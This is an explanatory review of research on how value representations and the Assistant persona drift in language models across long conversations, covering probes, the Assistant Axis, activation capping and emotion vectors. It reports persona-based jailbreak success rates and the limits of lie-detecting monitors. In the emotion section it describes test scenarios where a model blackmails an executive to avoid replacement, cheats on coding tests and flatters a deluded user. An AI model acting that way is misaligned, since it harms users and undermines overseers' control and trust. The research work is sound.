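# Drift of value representations over long conversations and many-shot context in language models

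## How values are read from a model's activations during a conversation

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that continue text. Developers train these models further to play one character by default, a helpful, honest and harmless Assistant. Researchers can inspect what a model computes as it produces a reply, and they have found internal signals that correlate with value-laden concepts such as truth, harm and refusal. Some hope to monitor these signals to detect when a model starts to lie.

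That hope depends on the signals keeping their meaning throughout a conversation, but two groups reported in January 2026 that the signals shift. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that answers on the factual side of such a signal at the start of a conversation can end up on the non-factual side. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found that models move away from the Assistant character when users talk about their distress or press the model about its own nature. Drift means any such change, in a signal or in behaviour, over one conversation or one long prompt, whatever its cause and whether or not it lasts.

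### What a conversation can change

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computation, and a user's messages don't change them. For each reply, the model processes the whole text so far, called the context, which consists of the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The only difference between the model at turn 1 and at turn 10 (a turn is one user message and the reply to it) is that it has more text to work from at turn 10. Starting a new conversation removes this difference, unless the product copies notes from the old conversation into the new context.

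A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and each of the model's layers adds to that list in turn. A layer adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small network that processes each token separately (*Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, 2024). The running total is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer for one token. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model used in many of these experiments, the list has 8,192 numbers and passes through 80 layers.

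A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text cannot change the activations of an earlier sentence. Drift occurs in how the model processes new text. If a researcher asks the same question at turn 1 and at turn 10, its tokens get different activations, because at turn 10 the model also attends to the earlier turns.

### Directions, projections and probes

A direction is a vector in the space of activations that correlates with a concept. The simplest way to find one is to subtract two averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with plain statements, such as which country a city is in, half of them true and half false. They recorded the activation at the same layer and the same position for every statement, and took

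d = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation for the true statements and μ₋ the average for the false ones. Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector, v = d / ‖d‖. The projection of any activation h is then the dot product s = h · v, which measures how far h lies along the direction.

Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands, and averaged (4, 3) for true statements and (1, −1) for false ones. The difference between these averages is d = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). A researcher then gives the model the same true statement at turn 1 and at turn 10.

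| | Activation | Projection | Projection minus midpoint (2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true statement | (4, 3) | 4.8 | +2.5 |
| Average false statement | (1, −1) | −0.2 | −2.5 |
| Test statement, turn 1 | (3, 3) | 4.2 | +1.9 |
| Test statement, turn 10 | (5, −2) | 1.4 | −0.9 |

The statement has moved from the true side to the false side. The subtraction in the last column only shifts the zero point. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) does the same by subtracting the training average before projecting. The score misses much of the change in the activation, which moved about 5.4 units while its projection changed by 2.8. If the activation had moved to (7, 0) instead, the projection would have stayed at exactly 4.2.

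A probe turns such a reading into a classification. Probes usually use logistic regression, which learns a weight vector w and an offset b from labelled examples and outputs a probability, p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means that the probe ranks every negative example above every positive one. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) points out that high scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that produces two kinds of output must encode the difference somewhere. The fair comparison is therefore with how well surface features of the text predict that difference.

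Whether the probe is frozen matters a great deal when measuring drift. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted a probe to predict whether first-turn answers were correct, then used the same weights v to compute a score at every later turn: sₜ = σ(v · h̃ₜ), where h̃ₜ is the activation at turn t, rescaled by the first-turn averages and spreads. Refitting the probe at each turn changes the measure between turns, which can change the result. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, got an AUROC of 0.080 from a refitted probe and 0.986 from a frozen one on the same trials. Freezing the probe does not guarantee that it measures truth. On one of Tran's models, the frozen probe's score rose both when a wrong answer stayed wrong and when it changed to the right one.

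Studies also differ in which tokens they read activations from. Lampinen and colleagues appended fixed yes/no questions to a conversation and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". Lu and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens in the model's reply. A fixed question keeps the wording constant, so any change in the activation must come from the context. An average over replies is closer to what the user sees, but it mixes changes in the model's state with changes in the reply's topic.

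### Steering

A probe can detect a distinction that doesn't affect the model's output. Steering checks for an effect by changing the activation while the model runs and observing what the model does. The simplest change is to add a multiple of the direction, h ← h + αv.

A direction that detects truth well may not work well for controlling a model. Marks and Tegmark used directions in LLaMA-2-13B's activations to try to make it treat false statements as true, and scored the effect from 0 (none) to 1 (full success). A difference-in-means direction from their statements about cities scored 0.77, and a logistic-regression direction from the same data scored 0.13, although the two methods classified statements about equally well. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in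 correct answers, while a direction that detected truth across every kind they tested made performance slightly worse.

A gentler form of steering only sets a floor. Lu and colleagues call it activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the projection is below the threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Otherwise, the activation does not change. With τ = 2.4 in the example above, the turn-1 activation stays the same and the turn-10 activation moves from (5, −2) to (5.6, −1.2).

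### Four things that "value drift" can mean

A model may represent a value differently as a conversation goes on, so that its activations for a lie or a harmful request project to a different point than they did at the start. A probe can detect this shift before the model writes anything unusual.

A model may also play a persona other than the Assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes persona drift as gradual movement away from the personality that the provider specified. A persona includes manner and self-description as well as values, so distance from the Assistant is a poor measure of how harmful a persona is. In Lu and colleagues' data, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but only the demon gives many harmful answers.

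Other studies track the values a model states. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) used a first-turn prompt to set a value such as benevolence high or low, then gave the model 100 consecutive questionnaire items. The answers drifted back towards neutral. In *Model vs. User* (2026), the assistant model expressed its own leaning strongly at the start of conversations and more mildly later, shifting in the direction the user was pulling. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports far less movement among simulated people with assigned values. By its strict criterion, 1.9% of personas drifted with GPT-4o and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B. But it compares the first two conversations with the complete history, so a persona that abandoned its assigned values within those two conversations would count as stable.

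Finally, drift can mean that a model makes different choices, such as helping with something it refused earlier or lying where it had told the truth. This is the meaning that matters for safety, and the other measurements cannot replace measuring it directly. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), users saw trait scores computed from activations at each turn. In one conversation, the empathy score was negative throughout and fell to −0.64 at turn 6, while the replies still read as supportive. A single case is not enough to tell whether the score detected something not visible in the text or was wrong.

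### Truth, honesty and the habit of honesty

Truth and honesty are different, though papers on drift often use the terms interchangeably. Marks and Tegmark defined truth as the factuality of a statement and excluded deception and obedience. For example, a model that answers "Paris is in Egypt" because the user asked for a wrong answer has written something false without deceiving anyone. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adds that a statement can be true within a story but false in the real world, and that a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows the right answer.

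Measuring honesty requires knowing what a model believes, as well as what it states and what the facts are. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls a model accurate when its belief matches the facts, and says that it lies when it contradicts its belief in order to make someone accept the false statement. "Belief" here means only the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions. The benchmark then puts the model under pressure, for instance to write a misleading press statement, and compares what it says with its belief. Repeating this over 1,500 cases measures how prone the model is to lying, which is the closest measure here to honesty as a trait. Among 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

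Most experiments that follow a truth signal through a conversation measure only factuality, and factuality probes do not transfer reliably to lying. Ying and colleagues tested them on sycophantic lies, where a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user, and got an AUROC of about 0.55, close to chance. In role-play, researchers must also decide whose beliefs determine whether a statement is a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the default Assistant's beliefs, so a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it denies that the Earth is round. The same statement would be honest if judged by the character's beliefs. A "truth" score that falls during role-play could therefore mean that the model is contradicting what the Assistant would say, and a score that stays high could mean that the probe is now tracking the character's beliefs.

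### Three accounts of drift

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so any change in its value representations must come from the text in its context. One explanation is that the change accumulates, with each exchange shifting the representations slightly in the same direction. If so, the measured shift should grow as the conversation gets longer, and the representations should not return abruptly to their earlier state when the subject changes.

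Lampinen and colleagues favour another explanation, in which the text suggests a role and the model's activations change to fit it. If they are right, the length of the conversation matters less than the role it suggests. A line or two that casts the model as a mystic could shift the activations as much as twenty turns would, and an equally short passage that casts it as a sceptic should reverse the shift.

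The signal may instead depend on the latest message. Lu and colleagues converted each user message into a numerical summary of its meaning and used it to predict where the next reply would fall between the Assistant and other characters. The summary explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. These results are evidence against a slow build-up, but they don't rule it out, because users respond to what came before. In a conversation that grows steadily more emotional, for example, the latest message is also the most emotional.

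The three accounts can all be partly true. To separate them, an experimenter has to hold something constant, for example by ending two different histories with the same message, or by keeping the topic and changing only the model's role. All three also assume that the probe measures the same concept at turn 10 as at turn 1. If it doesn't, the probe's score can change without any change in how the model treats the concept.

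### Replayed and self-generated conversations

Many experiments use replayed conversations because they need this control. The researcher places a transcript that the model did not write in its context, as if the model had written it. Every model then receives the same text, and the researcher can stop at any turn or replace a single reply. von Klinski and colleagues used a small version of this method to expose a flaw in lie detectors. They collected true answers from models acting as the Assistant and false ones from the same models acting as characters who deny plain facts. A probe could separate these using the opening instructions alone. When they placed both kinds of answer under the character's instructions, the AUROC of one published honesty probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 on Llama 3.3 70B.

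The drawback is that a model processes text it did not write somewhat differently from its own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read one another's answers and measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its prediction over many possible next tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. When asked, Llama-3.1-70B could often report that someone else had supplied the opening of its answer. G. and Lindsey warn that a model's behaviour after inserted text is not its natural behaviour.

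Self-generated conversations avoid this problem. Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user, while the tested model wrote all its own replies, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. But no two of these conversations are alike, and each side reacts to the other, so it is hard to tell which sentence changed the signal. Lampinen and colleagues used both replayed and live versions of a conversation about machine consciousness. They replayed an existing transcript to Gemma 3 27B, then held the conversation again live, keeping the user's side as close to the original as the new replies allowed. The factuality signal shifted in much the same way in both. This result comes from one conversation with one model, and it supports using replays to read activations more than using them to predict what a model would do.

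## Movement away from the Assistant persona across turns

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues tracked how close each reply came to the Assistant character from turn to turn, in conversations where the tested model wrote all its own replies. They tested Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all of which have the public weights that outside researchers need to read activations. None was a frontier model even in January 2026, and none wrote out its reasoning before answering (Qwen can, but the team turned that mode off).

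### Building the Assistant Axis

To measure closeness to the Assistant, the team used role-play to build a direction in activation space. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and hive, and to write five system prompts (text that an operator puts before the conversation starts) for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question with each prompt gave 1,200 responses per role.

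Models don't always adopt the role they are given, so the team used a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, to sort the responses into three groups. In the first, the model plays the role fully and never mentions being an AI. In the second, it still identifies as an AI but shows some of the role's attributes. In the third, it refuses or ignores the role, and the team discarded these responses. They kept the first two groups separate and used a group only if it had at least ten responses. For each group, they averaged the activations over all response tokens to get one role vector. They then had each model answer the same 240 questions as itself, with a neutral system prompt or none, and averaged the activations for those 1,200 responses too.

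The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

a = μ_A − (1/R) Σᵣ μᵣ

Here μ_A is the average activation of the default Assistant, μᵣ is the average for role r, and the sum runs over the R roles that the model played fully. Marks and Tegmark used the same difference-in-means method for true and false statements. A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its average activation onto v, the unit vector along a. A higher projection means the reply is closer to the Assistant.

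This calculation compares the default character's answers with those of invented characters, so the axis picks up whatever separates the default from a typical invented character, including tone, vocabulary and the habit of mentioning that it is an AI. It uses no labels for honesty, harm or any other value. The team also made vectors for 240 character traits and compared them with the axis. In Qwen, the traits at the Assistant end included "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible", and those at the other end included "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic". Most of these traits describe manner at least as much as values.

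Subtracting one average from another always produces some direction, so the team used principal component analysis to check whether this one matters to the model. The method finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction with the next most spread, and so on. They ran it on the role vectors alone, without the default Assistant. In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and evaluators. When they then placed the default Assistant on this component, it fell within 3% of one end of the range. On the other leading components, it fell in the middle. The Assistant Axis and the first component also point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular. So the direction along which the characters vary most is roughly the one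 that separates them from the Assistant.

On ordinary chat replies, all the components of persona space together explained only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations, and the rest probably reflects content and syntax. A reply can also score lower for reasons that have little to do with character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis, built from 40 neutral prompts that someone could as plausibly address to an assistant as to a talking dog, and treats it only as a scale. Any change that points partly along the axis will move the reading, so the study calculates how far random directions with the same overlap would move it and counts only the excess. Lu and colleagues made no such correction for topic or style when they tracked conversations, so a fall in their projection could partly reflect what a conversation is about.

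### Evidence that the axis affects behaviour

Steering experiments give stronger evidence that the axis matters. They used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually play while still calling themselves an AI. When the activations were pushed away from the Assistant and the models were asked questions such as "Who are you?", all three adopted the roles more fully. Qwen invented birthplaces and years of professional experience, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, and Llama split about evenly between human and nonhuman ones. A stronger push produced mystical, theatrical prose.

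Steering models towards the Assistant significantly lowered the rate of harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The team used an existing set of jailbreaks in which the system prompt assigns a character who would go along with a harmful request. They sampled 1,100 combinations of system prompt and question, covering 44 kinds of harm. Without steering, the models gave harmful responses 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same sort of question without an assigned character. With steering, the models mostly engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

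The axis also seems to exist before assistant training, which apparently builds on an existing distinction between helpful professionals and other kinds of character. The team used the axis from the assistant-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the base versions, which had only learned to continue text. When steered towards the Assistant end, the base models more often completed "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would, and less often described a religious purpose.

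### Conversations in four domains

The team used the simulated conversations described earlier to measure how models move along the axis in use. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played users seeking coding help, writing help, emotional support, or a philosophical discussion about AI. Each domain had five user characters with 20 topics each, so every pairing of user model and tested model produced 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The characters included a computer science student, a magazine editor and a graduate student struggling with perfectionism. The tested model had no system prompt. The team instructed the simulated users to write like people who want something, with one point per message, rarely more than two sentences, and few pleasantries. For each turn, the team averaged the reply activations over all conversations that reached it, then projected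 the average onto the axis.

The models moved only slightly during coding conversations and stayed within the Assistant's range throughout, as they did in most writing conversations. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they ended much further from the Assistant persona. This pattern held for all three tested models and all three simulated users. Gemma also moved somewhat during writing tasks, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice. Llama moved further in philosophical conversations than in therapy-like ones.

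The drift in therapy-like conversations is somewhat surprising, because therapists are among the characters that the Assistant end of the axis brings out in base models. A model that answered a distressed user as a professional therapist would be expected to stay near that end. The models apparently took on a different character, and in the case studies of distressed users the drifted replies read more like those of a devoted companion.

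Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the study from the company that makes Claude and employs three of the study's authors, says that models "steadily drift away" in these domains, but the averages don't show whether individual conversations moved steadily. If one conversation in ten dropped suddenly by 10 units at each turn and stayed there, the average would fall steadily by 1 unit per turn even though no conversation moved gradually. Conversations that end early also drop out of the average, so the later points describe a somewhat different set of conversations from the earlier ones.

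Some of the difference between domains is also present from the start. When the team repeated the measurement with the first principal component in place of the axis, projections for therapy-like and philosophical conversations either fell over time or started lower. Projections for some writing conversations started low and then rose. A conversation with a low projection at turn 10 may therefore have been just as low at turn 1, so measuring drift requires comparing projections across turns.

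Another difficulty is that simulated users drift too. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) took 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, kept the assistant's side as recorded, and had a model write the user's side. The projection of the simulator's activations onto a user-role direction fell as turns accumulated, under all four kinds of instruction tested. Giving the simulator demographic details about its character raised the projection overall but made it fall more sharply. If Lu and colleagues' simulated users changed in the same way, part of the movement late in their conversations could be a response to messages that had become less like a user's. They used three different simulators, which guards against the quirks of any one but not against a fault all three share. People did read all the transcripts to check that they seemed natural, and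 Lu and colleagues call for a replication with human users.

Coding conversations do not always keep models close to the Assistant persona. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long agentic coding sessions, in which a model works through a programming project with tools. It used a judge model to score behaviour and did not read activations. Some models drifted substantially from the Assistant's usual manner and others hardly at all, and the changes were mainly in tone and in how models described themselves. Each model was scored relative to its own result with filler text, so length alone is unlikely to explain the drift. These sessions are a much harder test than fifteen turns of coding help with a simulated student.

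### The messages that come before distant replies

The team next grouped the user messages by their embeddings (the numerical summaries of meaning mentioned earlier). They then described the groups whose messages led to replies with the lowest or highest projections.

| Before replies far from the Assistant | Before replies close to the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on itself, for instance by accusing it of hiding behind its training | Bounded tasks, such as writing a checklist |
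| Demanding a description of the model's own experience | Technical questions |
| Asking for a specific authorial voice, such as something rougher and more ironic | Editing and refining a text |
| Disclosing emotional vulnerability | Practical how-to questions |

Lu and colleagues present the messages in the left column as causes of drift, but they selected the groups by the next reply's position on the axis. A reply can be far from the Assistant when the previous one already was. The groups also mix requests with very different implications for safety. A user who asks for an ironic narrator and gets one has moved the model along the axis, but the model has only followed a harmless request, and the movement need not involve its values.

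### What the latest message can and cannot predict

The difference between where a reply lands and how far it has moved is the subject of the study's most informative analysis. For each tested model, the team had about 15,000 user messages. Let eₜ be the embedding of the message at turn t, scaled to length 1, and pₜ the projection of the reply that follows. They fitted two linear predictions from the same embeddings:

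pₜ ≈ w · eₜ + b  (position)

pₜ − pₜ₋₁ ≈ u · eₜ + c  (change since the previous reply)

They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that a long embedding doesn't just fit noise. R², the share of variation explained, was 0.53 to 0.77 for position but only 0.10 for change.

At first sight these numbers seem to conflict. If the message largely determines where the reply lands, why does it reveal so little about how far the model moved to get there? Two simplified models help. In the first, each reply starts afresh from the latest message:

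pₜ = f(mₜ) + noise

In the second, each message pushes the model on from wherever it was:

pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + g(mₜ) + noise

In the second model, the effects of successive messages accumulate. The latest message should therefore predict the change in position fairly well, because it produces that change. It should predict the position itself less well, because the position also reflects all the earlier messages. Lu and colleagues found instead that the latest message predicted the position better than the change.

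The first model fits better and also explains the low R² for change. Under that model, the change equals f(mₜ) − f(mₜ₋₁) plus noise, so it depends equally on the previous message, which the regression did not include. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position, and the noise in one reply is unrelated to the noise in the next. If consecutive messages were unrelated, the latest one would explain about 32% of the variation in change. But consecutive messages in a conversation resemble each other and produce similar positions, which leaves less change for the messages to explain. If the effects of neighbouring messages have a correlation of 0.55, the share drops to about 10%. An R² of 0.10 is therefore roughly what a model without accumulation would give.

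That is evidence against accumulation in which each message adds its own distinct push, but not against other kinds. For example, every turn of a therapy-like conversation might move the model by the same small amount, whatever the user wrote. The wording of a message would then not predict the size of the change. It could still predict the model's position, because messages late in such a conversation probably differ from early ones, and the regression could use that difference.

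Pooling the four domains also makes position easier to predict. A question about software tests and a confession of loneliness have very different embeddings, and their domains have different average positions, so a regression that only recognised the domain would already explain part of the variation. The pooled result doesn't show how much the message explains within a single domain or conversation, which is what matters for drift.

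Lu and colleagues also point out that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. If a warmer reply at turn 6 invites a more intimate message at turn 7, which in turn produces another warmer reply, the drift would build up across turns, but through the user's messages. A regression on the latest message would attribute all of that build-up to that message. The result is the same for the user either way, but the difference matters to a developer, because making the model less sensitive to its own earlier replies would do little about a build-up that happens through the user's messages.

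### Carry-over from the model's earlier replies

A direct test would keep the latest message fixed and vary the conversation history. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) came close to this in *Where is the Mind?*, with two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B. They used one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, in which a user gradually leads the model to talk as if it were conscious.

For every token it processes, a language model stores some results at each layer, and later tokens draw on these results through attention. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen the whole conversation and then edited the stored results for the model's own past replies, shifting them by about 15% along the Assistant Axis at layers 32 to 47 without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. A judge also scored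 its answers to 12 further questions about experience, morality and safety, from 0 (fully the Assistant) to 9 (fully the conscious-sounding character). The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

The latest message was identical in both conditions, so the difference came from how the model had processed its earlier replies. The experiment shows that this effect is possible, but how much it matters in ordinary conversations is harder to tell, because the edit is itself a form of steering, applied to earlier turns instead of the current one, and steering along this axis changes behaviour anyway. The experiment used a single conversation, and the authors call the results preliminary.

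Beckmann and Butlin's other experiment makes it less likely that the model carries its persona as one continuous state. They held the projection on the axis near the Assistant while the model wrote its replies, but not while it read the user's messages. The replies stayed near the Assistant, but the projections on the user's messages were nearly identical to those in the conversation without this intervention. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the axis describes the user while the model reads, and that the model recovers its persona from its past replies when it starts to write.

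Movement along the axis can also reverse without any intervention. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, the first message told Qwen to play a criminal dealing in illegal information. The projection started far from the Assistant and moved further away when the user asked about the character's background. It moved back towards the Assistant when the user asked for ordinary explanations, and after enough of those it was in the Assistant's range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the samples, though it had consistently complied before. The criminal role stayed in the context, so later turns must have changed how much it influenced the model. A process that only adds up the effects of earlier turns could also produce this return if explanations push towards the Assistant, but conversation length alone could not.

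### From position to harmful replies

The team tested whether distance from the Assistant goes with harmful behaviour, since that distance isn't harmful in itself. In the first turn, they had the model play one of the 275 roles and answer one of ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 openings. In the second turn, they followed every opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. They then compared the projection of the first reply with the share of second replies that were harmful.

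The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was moderate, with r between 0.39 and 0.52, so a straight line accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation. Models close to the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers, while some of those far away did so often and others seldom. For example, the angel and the demon from the previous section are at similar distances from the Assistant but differ in harmfulness.

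A monitor based on this axis would raise false alarms, because it would flag a benevolent character such as the angel as readily as a malicious one. A high projection is more informative than a low one, at least for these prompts, because harmful answers are unlikely when the projection is high.

The correlation also doesn't establish that a low projection causes harmful answers. The system prompt assigning the role was still present in the second turn, so it could have produced both the low projection and the harmful answer. The assigned roles also set the model's position in a single step rather than over many turns. A model that reaches the same projection after twelve turns of talk about loneliness has not been told to play a demon, and it may respond quite differently to a request for help with a crime.

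### Activation capping as a causal test

Separating position from the instruction that produced it requires changing one and leaving the other alone. Activation capping does this. In terms of the projection p = h · v, the formula from the previous section comes down to

p′ = max(p, τ)

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) borrows the method and calls this kind of lower limit a "floor", in contrast to plain addition, which shifts every token by the same amount. Suppose three tokens have projections of 9, 5 and −2, and the threshold τ is 6.

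| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original projection | 9 | 5 | −2 |
| After adding 4 to every token | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| After a floor at 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Addition pushes the first token, which needed no correction, further and still leaves the third below the threshold. The floor doesn't change the first token and adds 8 to the third, which is why Anthropic describes capping as a light intervention.

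To choose τ, Lu and colleagues collected 912,000 projections from the default Assistant and from models playing other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It is close to the average projection of the Assistant's own replies, so this floor must also raise the projections of many tokens in ordinary replies. The intervention is therefore more active in normal use than the word "light" suggests.

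Capping one layer had little useful effect, so the team capped several neighbouring layers at once and searched over which ones and how many. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They report no capping results for Gemma.

With these settings, harmful responses to the persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Both figures are relative reductions. From starting rates of 65.3 to 88.5%, a 60% cut would still leave harmful responses to 26 to 35% of the prompts. Performance held up on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved it slightly. However, the team chose the best setting by its results on these same tests, which tends to make it look better than it would on new prompts.

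The capping result is stronger evidence than the correlation because the jailbreak prompt was the same with and without capping, so the drop in harmful responses came from the change in activations. Capping along the first principal component, which points in a similar direction, reduced harmful responses less, so the exact direction also mattered. The axis has some influence on whether these models comply, whatever it represents.

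The jailbreak result is less direct evidence about drift over many turns, because each jailbreak assigned its character at the start. The evidence that capping also works after gradual movement comes from a few case studies, in which the researchers replayed the same user messages and the capped models gave better answers. A real user would have written different messages after reading different replies.

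It's also hard to infer a model's values from a fall in harmful replies. One model might adopt a criminal's aims along with the role, while another keeps its own aims and only writes what a criminal would say. A floor on the Assistant Axis could make both produce less harmful text. The four benchmarks don't distinguish them either, since none measures whether a model lies or what it chooses when its instructions leave the choice open. Telling them apart would require testing choices outside the role, for example by offering the model a decision that the character and the Assistant would make differently, in a request that doesn't call for staying in character.

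When the team replayed the conversation with the criminal character, the capped Qwen still played the part, but it steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused.

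## Emotional distress and delusion in long conversations

Conversations with distressed users were among those that moved models furthest from the Assistant, but a model's position on the Assistant Axis reveals little about how it represents the distress itself. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for signals of particular emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a leading model. They computed a direction, which they called an emotion vector, for each of 171 emotion words. Each vector represents the concept of an emotion regardless of who has it, so the same "afraid" vector can activate for a frightened user, a frightened character in a story or a warning that the Assistant is writing. The team takes no position on whether the model feels anything.

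### What emotion vectors change

To build the vectors, the team had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, without using the word for it. Twelve stories on each of 100 topics gave 1,200 stories per emotion. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be apparent, and then subtracted the average across all emotions:

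vₑ = μₑ − (1/171) Σₖ μₖ

Here μₑ is the average activation for stories about emotion e. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, because these probably reflect topic or style. To check that the vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words, they wrote a message from a cheerful user who had taken a painkiller and varied only the dose. The "terrified" reading just before the model's reply was much higher when the dose was dangerous.

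The team then tested whether the vectors affect stated preferences. They listed 64 activities, from explaining science to defrauding elderly people, and had the model choose between every pair. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the gap between two ratings to predict how often one side wins. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time after the rise and 15% after the drop.

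Some of the change in preference may come from the model misreading the options, so these figures don't show that a mood changed its preferences. The team steered only the tokens that described an activity, which changed how the model read that option. They also steered strongly, adding a vector half as long as a typical activation. At a somewhat lower strength, the model called defrauding elderly people "delightful and heartwarming", and at full strength its description was no longer about the activity at all.

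The experiments on misaligned behaviour used much weaker steering, applied throughout the task. In one, the model plays an email assistant at a company, learns that an executive is about to replace it, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. The team used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 in this experiment because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. In another, the model has to write code that passes a speed test no legitimate solution can pass, but it can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test cases.

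| Steering, at 5% of typical activation length | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

Each column covers a single scenario, but the coding result held across seven impossible coding tasks. The cheating rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. A generally negative mood doesn't explain the blackmail results, since steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. In the team's example of cheating under "desperate" steering, the text showed no clear sign of emotion, so a person reading only the transcript would have missed the cause.

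The result closest to conversations about delusions concerns sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them. One test message came from a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model suggested coincidence and selective memory, and proposed a way to test the belief. When steered towards "loving", it called the ability a gift and encouraged the user to paint happier scenes. Steering away from "loving" reduced sycophancy across the test set but made replies harsher. So a warm reply can be worse for a deluded user than a cooler one, even when both sound like a helpful assistant.

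### Whether an emotion can build up

Sofroniew and colleagues found that an emotion vector's reading at a given token reflects the emotion most relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. The vectors do not hold a lasting state, in which twenty turns of distress might gradually raise the "sad" or "desperate" reading until it changed the model's choices. The researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the Assistant's, such as a user who is relaxed about worrying chest pains. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings at the last token before the reply (r = 0.11), although only a few tokens separate the two. Readings at that last token predicted the emotional content of the reply's first 20 tokens (r = 0.87).

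The team also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe to detect a character's emotion even when the character hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, its accuracy was between 39 and 83%, compared with about 7% for guessing. But it responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

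Earlier emotions can affect later text without such a state, because the model can attend to earlier tokens. In one experiment, a user said that their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the model's later layers, the "happy" reading differed between versions throughout the description of the party, and markedly so just before the reply. The first sentence remained relevant, and the model kept drawing on it.

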